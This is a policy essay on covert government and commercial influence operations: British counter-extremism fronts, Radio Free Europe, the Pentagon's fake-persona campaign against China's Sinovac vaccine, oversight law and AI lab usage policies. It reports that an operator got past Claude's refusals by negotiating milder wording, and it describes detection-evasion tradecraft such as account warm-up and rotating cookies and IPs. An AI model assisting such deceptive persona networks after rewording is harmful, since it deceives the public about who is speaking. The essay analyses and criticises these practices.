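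That May, the Guardian and CAGE, a campaign group that opposes British counter-terrorism policy, revealed how the unit worked. The Guardian's article, which the Middle East Forum republished as *Revealed*, quoted the unit's private description of an operation running at "industrial pace and scale". A contractor, Breakthrough Media, produced campaigns that went out under the names of community groups. Statewatch's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* notes that some of the charities fronting them did not know of the contractor's government connection. One campaign, Fightback Starts Here, had won wide coverage as "Muslim-led". Statewatch's *UK 'grassroots' anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office* reports that a Home Office catalogue marked "Not for public discourse" listed another, #MakingAStand, as a "RICU Product".

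The government hid its role in the campaigns, so this was source deception carried out through real people, even though the campaigns may have been truthful and the people who fronted them sincere. A parent worried about a son might have trusted one of these groups precisely because it was not the government. Miller and Massoumi argued in written evidence to Parliament that the groups' closeness to the unit undermined their claims to be independent. CAGE's *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* (2016) makes a stronger claim in its title. That claim is plausible, but CAGE opposes the programme and did not measure trust before and after the revelations.

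Radio Free Europe survived a similar exposure. The station began broadcasting to communist countries in July 1950 and asked the American public for donations, while the CIA secretly paid most of the bills. In January 1971 Senator Clifford Case confirmed the CIA funding on the Senate floor, which many in Washington already suspected. According to *Radio Free Europe's Cost*, a newspaper editorial in the CIA's archive, he said the station's appeals had used free advertising reportedly worth $12 million to $20 million in a year and had apparently raised less than $100,000.

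The station nearly closed. In June, the CIA's acting director told the head of Radio Liberty, its sister station for the Soviet Union, to prepare for liquidation (Cushman, 1971), and sent Radio Free Europe's parent body a similar letter. Congress approved temporary money at the last minute and later funded the station openly, under a board appointed by the president. *A Look Back* (2007), the CIA's own account, described it as still on the air 36 years after Case's speech. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, many experts thought that keeping up the pretense once the secret was out would put the station's credibility at risk.

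The station's survival is good evidence that Congress valued it, but weaker evidence that listeners in Warsaw trusted it as much as before. They had reasons to forgive it, since they could check some of its news against what they saw around them and had few other sources. Many had probably assumed that Americans were paying for it, because communist governments had been protesting to Washington about the broadcasts. The Americans who donated money may have had the most reason to feel cheated.

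Radio Free Europe could also end the secrecy about its funding and keep the same journalists. The British groups could have announced their funding too, though they would have lost some of their audience. An invented fact-checker in Bangui cannot continue this way after exposure, because there is no real person to fund openly.

What a government does after exposure may also matter if, as Tyler found, legitimacy depends on fair procedure. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who had dealt with the police or a court in the meantime judged the authorities less by whether they got the result they wanted than by whether an official had listened to them and treated them with respect. After 1971, Radio Free Europe's funding went through public hearings, votes and an oversight board. In Britain, according to CAGE, the government used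 the Official Secrets Act to conceal the contractor's role. On Tyler's account, we would expect the British response to have done more harm to legitimacy than the American one.

A more recent American study, *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025), points the same way. It found that people preferred labels and fact-checking advertisements, which are open and leave users to decide, to the removal of posts or accounts. The study did not cover covert counter-messaging, but a hidden programme lacks both of those qualities.

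### Costs that fall on someone else

Voters at home may not punish a government for meddling abroad. *The Meddling American Voter?* (Levin and Musgrave, 2023) found no taboo among Americans against their own government's interference in foreign elections. Neither American interests nor the protection of democracy was enough alone to win support, but approval rose when a party served both, when the democracy was long established, or when a rival such as Russia was already interfering. People who favor using an adversary's methods against it usually make that last argument, so they have some public opinion on their side.

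In *To What End?*, Levin and Musgrave (2025) tested how the purpose of an election intervention affects public approval. In one experiment, with 1,515 people, approval was about 13 points higher when the aim was to prevent atrocities than when it was to keep an ally. In another, the most popular answer for every purpose was not to intervene at all. About 30 percent would have accepted measures that included election interference for humanitarian reasons, 26 percent to protect the economy and 20 percent to preserve American leadership. Christian respondents were about 11 points less willing to intervene for Muslim victims than for Christian ones, which is a reason to doubt that the views of voters at home can stand in for those of the foreigners a policy affects.

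These results show that people tolerate meddling, but not that they tolerate deception. The interference the researchers asked about in most detail was a contribution to a party's campaign funds. All the scenarios were also hypothetical future events, whereas exposure confronts voters with something their government has already done and hidden. In earlier work from 2021, the same researchers found that Americans usually prefer open interference to covert interference and oppose methods such as spreading fake news about a candidate. The public's tolerance also had limits when a real operation was exposed. In a 1974 poll, after the press had revealed covert American action against Chile's elected president, 69 percent of Americans called it wrong. The revelations forced reforms on the intelligence agencies.

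People in the targeted country react differently. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) found that Americans were more likely to condemn foreign interference in their politics, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation if the foreign power had helped the other party. If people elsewhere react in the same way, an exposed operation does a government little harm among those who already agreed with it and a lot among everyone else, who are usually the people a ministry's personas are meant to reach.

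Research on political parties has found an even wider gap between disapproval and punishment. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. In the first, 1,199 people rated fifteen ways a campaign might use AI. The most unpopular was filling social media with fake grassroots support, which is what a network of synthetic personas does. It worried 76 percent of those who rated it, and 70 percent thought it broke the norms of campaigning.

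In the second study, 1,985 people read about deceptive uses of AI, read about harmless uses, or read nothing. Reading about deception did not change how fair they thought elections were or how much they liked the parties. The third study recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents and attributed the deception to a particular party. None of the groups, including the accused party's opponents, liked that party significantly less afterwards, although its own supporters agreed that it had broken a norm.

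In the second study, 38 percent of people who had read about deception supported a complete stop to the development and use of AI, compared with 29 percent of the control group. Those who had read about deception also reported feeling less control over their own lives. Jungherr and colleagues call these effects externalities, the economists' term for effects on people outside a transaction. A rival's deepfakes would therefore do some harm even to a campaign that used AI honestly, for example to translate leaflets.

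A ministry should be careful about relying on this finding. American parties have loyal supporters in a polarised country, while a foreign government has few in Bangui or Bamako. The participants also read a short text once, whereas an adversary can keep a real scandal going for months. Still, the finding weakens a common argument for restraint. If deceivers suffer no penalty for their deceptions, fear of being caught will not restrain them enough, even when the total harm is large.

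### The liar's dividend

Exposure can also help people who had nothing to do with the deception. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by a hypothetical response in which the politician called the story misinformation, apologised, simply denied it or said nothing. The false claims of misinformation either blamed political opponents or appealed to general doubt, telling people that "you can't know what's true these days" (quoted in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*).

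Both versions won the politicians more support than silence or an apology, and at least as much as a plain denial. They worked across party lines, mainly against written reports, but largely failed when participants could watch a video of the scandal. They did not generally reduce trust in the media.

The result for video may already be out of date, since Schiff and colleagues published it in February 2024, before convincing AI video was common. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that supporters of Sudan's army claimed that Hmedti, leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. Deepfake detection contradicted them. In a survey by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports, only 52.6 percent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him since the claim believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. Many had a motive for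 doubt, as a third of the wider sample said they had felt happy at reports of his death. The survey is not directly comparable to an experiment on American scandals, but it shows that video no longer settles an argument among people who want it to be false.

Neither study tested whether a democracy's own fakes make such excuses more believable. They probably do, and the type of fake probably matters. A documented American deepfake would give a dictator caught on a genuine recording a ready excuse. The exposure of a network of fake commenters would help him less, because it would show that Americans hide who is speaking, not that they forge evidence. He could make better use of it against local critics, by calling them foreign agents. One more fake may do little extra damage when so many already exist, since American politicians benefited from the excuse without any government scandal to cite.

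### The arithmetic of being found out

An official can weigh the harm from exposure with a simple formula. Let B be what a deceptive programme would achieve beyond the best honest alternative, p the chance that someone exposes it, and C the harm exposure would do. The programme is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × C. If the harm from exposure would be ten times the added benefit, the chance of exposure has to be below 10 percent.

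That chance rises quickly with the number of personas. If each persona has an independent chance q of discovery, the chance that all n of them stay hidden is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the chance that investigators find at least one is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q, the chance that any one persona is discovered, is 0.5 percent. A single persona will almost certainly go undetected. The chance that at least one is discovered is about 50 percent with 139 personas, 78 percent with 300, and more than 99 percent with 1,000. AI has made additional personas nearly free to create, but each one still raises the risk of discovery.

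The 0.5 percent is an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. It also has to be tied to a time period. If it is an annual chance, 60 personas running for five years carry the same 78 percent risk as 300 running for one year. The Pentagon's covert network in the Middle East and Central Asia ran for almost five years.

Discovery also does the sponsor little harm unless investigators trace the personas back to it, and often they do not. Facebook tied the French accounts in Africa to individuals associated with the military, but not to the French state. If investigators could identify the sponsor behind only one in five discovered personas, q would fall to 0.1 percent, and the chance of exposure would be 26 percent with 300 personas and 63 percent with 1,000.

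The least realistic assumption is independence. Personas in one programme share a contractor, software, servers and working hours, so whatever exposes one may expose the rest. In Britain, CAGE could list campaigns by several unconnected groups because the same company had worked on them. The French advertising agency that Anthropic caught exposed itself partly by publishing nearly identical articles minutes apart. The table holds q at 0.5 percent and shows how much the assumption matters.

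| How discovery works | 10 personas | 300 personas | 1,000 personas | What the sponsor loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find each persona separately | 5% | 78% | 99.3% | Only those found, on average 1.5 out of 300 |
| All the personas stand or fall together | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | The whole network |
| Investigators find personas separately, but any one leads them to the rest | 5% | 78% | 99.3% | The whole network |
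| The same, plus a 10% chance that an insider leaks the programme | 14% | 80% | 99.4% | The whole network |

If the personas could only be exposed all together, the programme would be much less likely to be exposed than the simple formula implies, but an exposure would destroy all of it. The third row probably better reflects how investigators work, since they start from one suspicious account and follow its connections. Insider leaks matter most to small programmes, so a ministry that runs ten careful personas is more likely to be exposed by its own staff than by Facebook.

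The formula can also lead to bad decisions. If each persona brings a benefit of 1 and exposure does harm of 400 whatever the programme's size, a programme with 100 personas has an expected harm of 158 and a benefit of 100, so it isn't worthwhile. With 1,000 personas, the expected harm is 397 and the benefit is 1,000, so the programme appears worthwhile. Once exposure is almost certain, extra personas seem to add no further risk. An official who accepted this reasoning would conclude that a government likely to be caught should deceive on a huge scale.

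The mistake is in the two assumptions about benefit and cost. Most fake accounts attract hardly any followers, so the thousandth is unlikely to add as much as the first. The harm from exposure almost certainly grows with the number of people deceived. C also depends on whose losses the official counts. The vaccination ruse brought the CIA some bad publicity and led it to make a promise, but it also led to more cases of polio in Pakistan. A rule-bound actor that answers to the public should include both kinds of harm in C, though an agency calculating for itself has every reason to leave out the harm to others.

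### Measuring the price

Researchers could improve their estimate of C more easily than their estimates of the other two quantities. Karlsson's *Trust, election interference and coordinated inauthentic behavior* sets out a design for an experiment to test whether British people would trust the media, political institutions and other people less after reading an invented news article about fake accounts interfering in the 2019 general election. Researchers could get closer to the question here by changing the article to say that the reader's own government had run the accounts, against foreigners in one group's version and against citizens in the other's.

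The proposed experiment with Malians, some of whom would learn at the end that a helpful local was a French invention, could also vary France's response. Some participants would read that France had denied everything, and others that it had admitted the deception and begun openly funding real journalists. A week later, the researchers would show both groups a true warning from the embassy and another from a local reporter. If the admission restored belief in either, the history of Radio Free Europe would look less like luck. If people stopped believing the reporter as well as the embassy, the deception would have damaged the credibility of someone who had deceived nobody.

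Behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, and the vaccine study shows how to use it without staging an experiment. In Britain, researchers could compare groups named in the May 2016 revelations with similar groups that were not, tracking how many people attended events or asked for help before and after. The groups would have to share their records, and some may not want to. A fall among the named groups alone would measure the effect CAGE asserted. A fall among both would suggest that the suspicion had spread, but the method could not then rule out other causes.

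The chance of exposure is hard to estimate because nobody can count the operations that stay hidden. A method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake might work here. Two teams would search the same platform without sharing their results. If one found 40 covert networks, the other found 50, and 20 were on both lists, the second team would have caught half of the first team's networks. It probably caught about half of all the networks, which puts the total near 100, with about 30 that neither team found. Clumsy networks are easier for both teams to spot, so this method would probably underestimate the number of hidden networks and overestimate a careful operator's chance of exposure.

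## Can limits on official deception hold?

An estimate of the damage exposure would do restrains a government only if someone makes it honestly beforehand and has the power to stop the operation. The best-documented test is a US military campaign that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021 and used fake Filipino personas to warn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine. Reuters reporters uncovered it in June 2024 after interviewing more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers. Interaksyon carries their full account in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024).

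### The campaign against Sinovac

In March 2020, Chinese officials suggested without evidence that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, and Chinese operatives set up fake accounts to spread a similar story. China was also offering masks, ventilators and eventually vaccines to poorer countries, while the American vaccine programme put Americans first. Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, asked Xi Jinping for early access to a vaccine and said his country would stop challenging China in the South China Sea. American commanders feared they were losing an ally.

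General Jonathan Braga, who led US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors to respond. Psychological operations soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, did the work. The reporters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions, almost all created in summer 2020. The accounts posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post said that China's masks, protective equipment and vaccine were fake and only the virus was real.

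Sinovac's vaccine was still in trials that summer, so some doubt about it was reasonable. The World Health Organization later approved it, and for about a year it was the main vaccine Filipinos could get. An officer involved admitted that nobody had considered public health, saying, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, started its own version that summer. It exploited a dispute over whether some vaccines contain pork gelatin, which many Muslims regard as forbidden. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork, and many religious authorities held that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible anyway. One image used a Chinese flag as a curtain between women in hijabs and pigs stuck with syringes. Investigators at X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to the command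 and its contractors.

The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but nobody knows how many people refused a vaccine because of the posts. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. But supplies were short, and an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many people wary. By the end of 2023 the country had given 48.7 million doses of Sinovac, according to The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign*. The Pakistan study makes it plausible that the campaign led to deaths, but no comparable study has tested this in the Philippines.

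### Why the law allowed it

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security, and must normally report the action to the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. The president must also have a written plan for responding if that type of activity becomes public.

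A fake Filipino account on X fits this definition, but the statute exempts "traditional" military activities. In December 2019 Congress added clandestine military operations in the "information environment" to that category, including operations far from any fighting, through Section 1631 of that year's defence act, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. So the CIA would have needed the president's signature to run these accounts, while the Pentagon needed only the defence secretary's. The exemption also changed congressional oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that the intelligence committees oversee covert action, while the defence committees are briefed on the military's operations.

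| Rule | Who approves | What Congress learns, and when | Protection for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action statute | The president, in writing | Intelligence committees receive the finding, normally beforehand | Bans action intended to influence US politics, opinion, policy or media |
| Section 1631 (December 2019) | The president or the defence secretary | Defence committees get a quarterly briefing on operations already carried out | Officials must manage the risk that Americans see material meant for foreigners |
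| Section 398 (December 2022) | A commander of one of the military's major commands | Defence committees get written notice within 48 hours after a new plan begins, and an annual report | Bans spending on clandestine operations designed to influence the same four things |

None of these rules requires the military to tell foreigners the truth. In *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* (The Washington Post, 2022), Nakashima reported that Pentagon policy discouraged falsehoods but no specific rule forbade them. She also found that in 2020 Facebook had disabled Central Command personas in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu groups that were countering China's story with accurate information from American health officials. The same command also spread the pork rumour that year. Anyone who proposes to license personas only for true messages has to explain how the licence would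 have allowed the first programme and stopped the second.

### Who objected, and who could stop it

The Pentagon used to need an embassy's approval for psychological operations in peacetime. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as combat and let commanders bypass the State Department. At least six senior diplomats responsible for the region raised sound objections to Braga's plan on video calls, but they could no longer veto it. They argued that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear, and one later told the reporters, "We're stooping lower than the Chinese." Another had warned that the relationship with Manila was "hanging from a thread".

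Esper's order is also a problem for Tramazzo's proposal to allow deepfakes in war and forbid them in peace. The order let commanders act as though the distinction no longer mattered, even though the United States was not at war with China.

Facebook easily spotted the military's accounts. In summer 2020 David Agranovich, its director for threat disruption, warned a senior Pentagon official that adversaries could find them too. The military replied that many of the accounts were for counterterrorism and promised to stop its Covid propaganda, but the campaign continued. After Joe Biden's inauguration, Facebook took its complaint to the National Security Council, which in spring 2021 ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging. Some posts appeared after the order, and the Pentagon later said its messaging on vaccines and the origins of Covid ended in August 2021, about a year after Facebook's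 first warning.

So platform detection worked, but the platforms could not make the Pentagon stop. White House officials from a new administration had to do that. X removed the Philippine accounts only in 2024, after Reuters asked about them. Klonick thinks American platforms are losing their independence, which matters partly because a company that wants a government's favour may be slower to complain. European law offers a partial remedy. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* notes, and no American law requires the same.

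Congress had less effect. Before the campaign, it had mainly widened the military's authority, which commanders "got really excited" about, an official told Nakashima. Members should have heard about the operation in a quarterly briefing, but the briefings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone mentioned the pork claims. The Reuters reporters don't describe any committee stepping in.

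### The 2022 review

The complaints led to an internal Pentagon review in late 2021, which found the anti-vaccine operation and other messaging that one official described as "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. According to a draft, the false material resulted from weak training and poor supervision of contractors, and the problem was not systemic. Nakashima reports that Pentagon leaders did little with the review until Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published their study of the covert accounts in August 2022. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, then told the commands to account for their operations, including their targets, tools and results. Malay Mail (2022) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman confirmed the review but not who had run the accounts.

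The draft's verdict is hard to accept. Two commands ran anti-vaccine campaigns in different regions, under an order from the defence secretary that removed the diplomats' veto. Their accounts stayed active after the military had promised Facebook to stop. Poor supervision explains some of the posts, but senior officers chose the campaigns' aim.

The Pentagon rescinded parts of Esper's order, told commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the countries concerned, and restricted operations aimed at whole populations. Congress added the 48-hour notice and the annual report in December 2022. But the Pentagon's auditors also criticised General Dynamics IT, the main contractor, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. An agency that acts on that criticism will try to hide its next campaign better. In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to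 keep providing clandestine influence services.

DiResta's research suggests that some of the limits have held. Paid advertisements seem to have replaced fake personas, and they promote seven related news sites, the earliest launched in 2023. When she checked 42 articles from a site aimed at Latin America, she found slanted framing but only one major factual error, a confusion between two drug cartels.

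However, the sites are less open about who pays for them. Earlier ones named Central Command as their sponsor, while the two that The Intercept first identified mention only an unnamed media organisation with US government funding. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 bylines she catalogued, although some may belong to real writers who need to hide their identities. She found only one user responding to the posts who correctly identified American funding. General Dynamics IT was buying Google advertisements for all seven sites, which links it to them but does not prove who directs their content. The Pentagon seems to have stopped most of its lying about events and much of its faking of popularity, while still concealing some of its involvement.

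These gains are easy to reverse. One defence secretary removed the diplomats' veto with an order, and another could do the same. The State Department may not resist as it did in 2020, since Rubio's 2026 cable told diplomats to coordinate with the psychological operations units that their predecessors had tried to stop. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments to next year's defence bill, would rename these operations in one statute from "military information support operations" to "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare". The new name would not change who approves them, but it would encourage officials to treat peacetime persuasion as combat.

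### What exposure brought in Manila

Filipinos learned about the campaign almost three years after it ended, too late to protect anyone who had believed the posts, but the publicity did prompt official responses. The health department called for an investigation, and Reuters' *Philippines seeking US clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation on Filipinos* (2024) reported that on 25 June the foreign ministry was still waiting for the Pentagon to explain itself. At a Senate hearing that day, Imee Marcos, who chaired the foreign relations committee, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical" and wondered whether the country had any legal recourse.

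According to a document with the same date, the Pentagon told Manila that it had questioned the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, that it had made "some missteps" and that oversight had improved. Neither government published the document. Duterte's former spokesman described it on a podcast, and Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) carries the Reuters report that confirmed its contents. Publicly, a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters had cited, but he would not say whether contractors were.

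The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used the story to argue that Washington treated the Philippines as a "pawn" and a "consumable". The alliance survived, and The Diplomat expected the Philippines to remain one of the most pro-American countries in the world. This is evidence that a government can keep an ally after its deception is exposed. But the patients and health workers, who had the most reason to complain, had no part in deciding whether to forgive the deception.

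### Europe's rules on manipulation and labels

The European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, and at first appears much stricter. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

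The labelling duties in Article 50 followed on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The makers of AI generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving products already on the market until February 2027 to comply.

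The exceptions cover much of what governments would want to do. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use AI personas to run a campaign like the Sinovac one without breaking the Act. The labelling duties also do not apply where the law authorises a system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A European police force could therefore use a persona like Massive Blue's "Jason" without a label if national law authorised it. For chatbots, this exception requires safeguards for other people's rights and excludes systems that the public uses to report crimes.

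The Act's ban on manipulation has no exception for the police, but it applies only when the harm is significant. Frightening people away from a vaccine in a pandemic would probably meet that test. A health ministry's use of a chatbot persona to post only accurate corrections probably would not, although the ministry might still have to disclose that the persona was a chatbot. The Act is most likely to restrain civilian ministries, and even an interior ministry could argue that its counter-extremism work is exempt as a matter of national security.

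### Posts that come home

Officials break the two American bans on domestic propaganda if they intend or design an operation to influence Americans, but not merely because Americans read it. The reporters found no evidence that the Philippines campaign targeted Americans. But about 1.7 million people in the United States speak Tagalog at home, and many use the same platforms as their relatives in Manila. A nurse in California could have read that Chinese vaccines were fake and passed it on to her family. Health experts told the reporters that doubts about one vaccine often spread to others, so the posts could have undermined trust in the American vaccines that Washington wanted people to take.

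Section 1631 created an adviser who must run a "rigorous risk management process" to limit such exposure. Language is not much of a barrier, since one of DiResta's seven sites publishes in English about space and another publishes in Tagalog, Korean and Ukrainian, among other languages. Her figures suggest that unpromoted posts reach few people outside the target audience by accident. The Latin American site's English account drew only 2,426 views over 135 posts. Advertisers can also limit spillover by choosing the country where their ads appear. However, posts from the network's main X accounts had more than 67 million views. If 1% came from the United States, that would be more than 670,000 views, but nobody has published the real share.

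Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) criticised a newer arrangement in which the Pentagon had "enlisted" influencers on X. An influencer's followers can live anywhere, so it would be hard to say which country such a post was designed for.

A government's deception can also fool its own officials. An American analyst who used social media to measure Filipinos' distrust of China in 2020 might have counted the accounts run from Tampa. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the accounts were designed to look like Filipino opinion, and only a small group of officials knew they were fake.

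### Who gets to call it defence

Officials and sellers can describe almost any influence operation as defensive. Section 1631 authorises clandestine operations to "defend" the country, its allies and its interests. A Pentagon spokeswoman, asked about the vaccine campaign, said the military used social media to counter "malign influence attacks". China had spread a false story about the virus, but the posts about masks and pork did not correct it.

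The Malaysian platform whose operator Anthropic banned in 2026 shows the same problem on the commercial side. The platform was labeled defensive, but its operator advertised it in documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The operator had loaded it with census data and millions of voter records. It sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive divisions.

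The platform's fake X accounts each went through a warm-up period to look real before the operator used them. Software renewed their cookies and IP addresses to avoid detection. Customers could set how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic did not link that request to his office. It found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities and rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

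Claude refused some of the work, including after it identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. A reviewer who relies on a proposal's own description can be persuaded in the same way.

A regulator offered such a product could ask what it would do on a day with no disinformation to counter. A detection tool would have nothing to report, but this platform would keep posting. A simpler rule would be to refuse any "defensive" tool that can create accounts or publish under names other than the buyer's. That rule would have excluded the Malaysian platform however it was marketed, and it would still allow a ministry to buy software that finds fakes.

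### One bad process or a bad practice

Supporters of rare exceptions can reply that the Philippines campaign discredits the way it was approved and supervised, not the practice itself. Esper had removed the diplomats' veto, and the Pentagon had too little control over its contractors. The deepfake review that Byman and his colleagues propose would have given the State Department a say again. Michael Lumpkin, a former head of the Global Engagement Center, told Nakashima that clandestine influence should have a narrow role with "intrusive oversight". The National Security Council's order to stop the campaign also shows that a White House can end a bad operation when it wants to.

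This reply is right about the review. Six diplomats raised the right objections before the campaign began, and a process in which those objections counted would probably have prevented it. Requiring the embassies' approval had been such a process, but a defence secretary ended the requirement after finding it inconvenient. A new one would need protection in law, so that removing it would take a public vote in Congress and not a secret order.

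A flat ban on some subjects may be easier to keep than case-by-case review. The Center for Global Development's *It's Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* proposes such a ban for public health, noting that people in countries like the Philippines had a choice between Sinovac and no vaccine in 2021. The ban would have to cover every agency, unlike the White House's promise after the Pakistan ruse, which bound only the CIA.

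Supporters could strengthen their case with a record of operations that officials refused, changed or halted. Without one, nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate. Suppose a review board received 50 proposals and refused 30, and one of the other 20 ended like the vaccine campaign. The failure rate would be 5 percent, and readers could judge whether the 30 refusals had prevented something worse.

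The number of refusals alone can mislead, however. The secret American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance granted more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and refused about a dozen, which made it look like a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the court had required substantive changes to about a quarter of the applications it received over a recent three-month period. The record would therefore need to include required changes, the reasons for refusals, and how long it took to stop an operation after someone objected.

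A clean record would also prove less than it seemed to. If 20 approved operations had produced no known disaster, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This assumes someone would have noticed a disaster, and in the Philippines noticing took four years.

The government could publish the totals without identifying any operation. Congress could start with Section 398 of the U.S. Code, which requires an annual report to the defence committees listing each plan the military carried out, with its audience and cost. The report does not have to list rejected plans.

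## Do the same reasons bind AI labs and civil society?

No law requires an AI company or a campaign group to report its deceptions to Congress. The rules on covert influence apply to governments, which have armies, police forces and public money. Labs and civil society groups have none of these, and people can draw opposite conclusions from this difference.

One view is that civil society groups should have more freedom to deceive than governments. Someone who confides in an interior ministry's fake persona may be arrested, whereas a charity cannot arrest anybody. Beetham's conditions for legitimacy concern power over other people, and a charity has little of it. Some groups also work in countries where no court, election or newspaper gives them an honest way to be heard.

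Another view is that AI labs and civil society groups should have less freedom to deceive than governments, because the best excuses for official deception depend on holding office. In Walzer's example, a leader orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. He does so because the residents are his responsibility, and in a democracy they can vote him out. The head of an AI company has no duty of national defence and never faces an election. Bok's argument against lying applies whether or not someone holds office, since everyone relies on other people's honesty. Labs and charities may also lose more when people stop believing them. A government can still collect taxes from people who think it lies, but a fact-checking group is of no use to them.

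The case for more freedom is strongest when a speaker only withholds a name, and weakest when the speaker claims to be somebody else.

### What labs forbid their customers

Among the large American labs, Anthropic has the most detailed rules on influence operations. Its *Usage Policy* bans fake personas, accounts, news outlets and organisations that mislead people about who is speaking, how many people hold a view, or whether they are talking to a human. Customers also may not hide who paid for a message meant to sway the public or officials, plant misleading sites for search engines and AI systems to draw on, or build and sell tools for any of this.

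OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain similar, briefly worded bans on deceit, impersonation and election interference. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating someone without disclosure and passing off AI output as purely human work, but only where the aim is to deceive. It does not mention hidden sponsors or networks of fake accounts, though its general ban on "deceptive actions" presumably covers most of them.

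| Proposed use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented local who posts only true corrections | Bans it explicitly | Bans it as deceit | Probably bans it as a deceptive action |
| A true article with a hidden sponsor | Bans it explicitly | Probably bans it as deceit | Has no specific rule |
| A chatbot that admits to being an AI and campaigns truthfully for a candidate | Allows it | Bans it | Has no specific rule |
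| Exceptions | Contracts with selected governments | Approved partners, case by case | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, and uses with substantial public benefit |

OpenAI's ban on the honest chatbot comes from its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which forbid anyone to produce campaign messages at scale, even if a person reviews each one. The company says this gives the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Anthropic once had a similar rule against promoting any candidate, party or issue, but now concentrates on deception. OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, because its staff do not have to judge whether a campaign is misleading. But it also stops charities and parties from using an open method of persuasion honestly.

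### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic can relax its restrictions by contract for some government customers. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and says that the ban on disinformation campaigns remains. When Anthropic announced its first exceptions, it listed identifying covert influence campaigns among the permitted uses. An agency may therefore use Claude to look for fake personas, but not to spread disinformation through them.

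The promise appears in a help article, but the main policy lets Anthropic adapt restrictions whenever it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. The word "disinformation" may also not cover a persona that hides its sponsor but tells the truth. Defenders of a flat ban and many of their critics disagree about such personas.

OpenAI leaves governments more room. In its principles for national security partnerships, it rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without proper human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not list influence operations against foreigners, or categorically exclude intelligence or offensive military operations. The three restrictions it announced for its Pentagon agreement concern surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026),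 military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement, but the psychological operations staff who ran the campaign against Sinovac did not work for the NSA.

That campaign targeted Filipinos, had people in charge at every stage and rested on authority from Congress and the defence secretary, so it would not clearly have broken any of OpenAI's limits on government use. OpenAI's general ban on deceit would still apply unless the company waived it, and there is no sign that it has. But outsiders cannot check whether it did, because OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract as of March (The Intercept, 2026).

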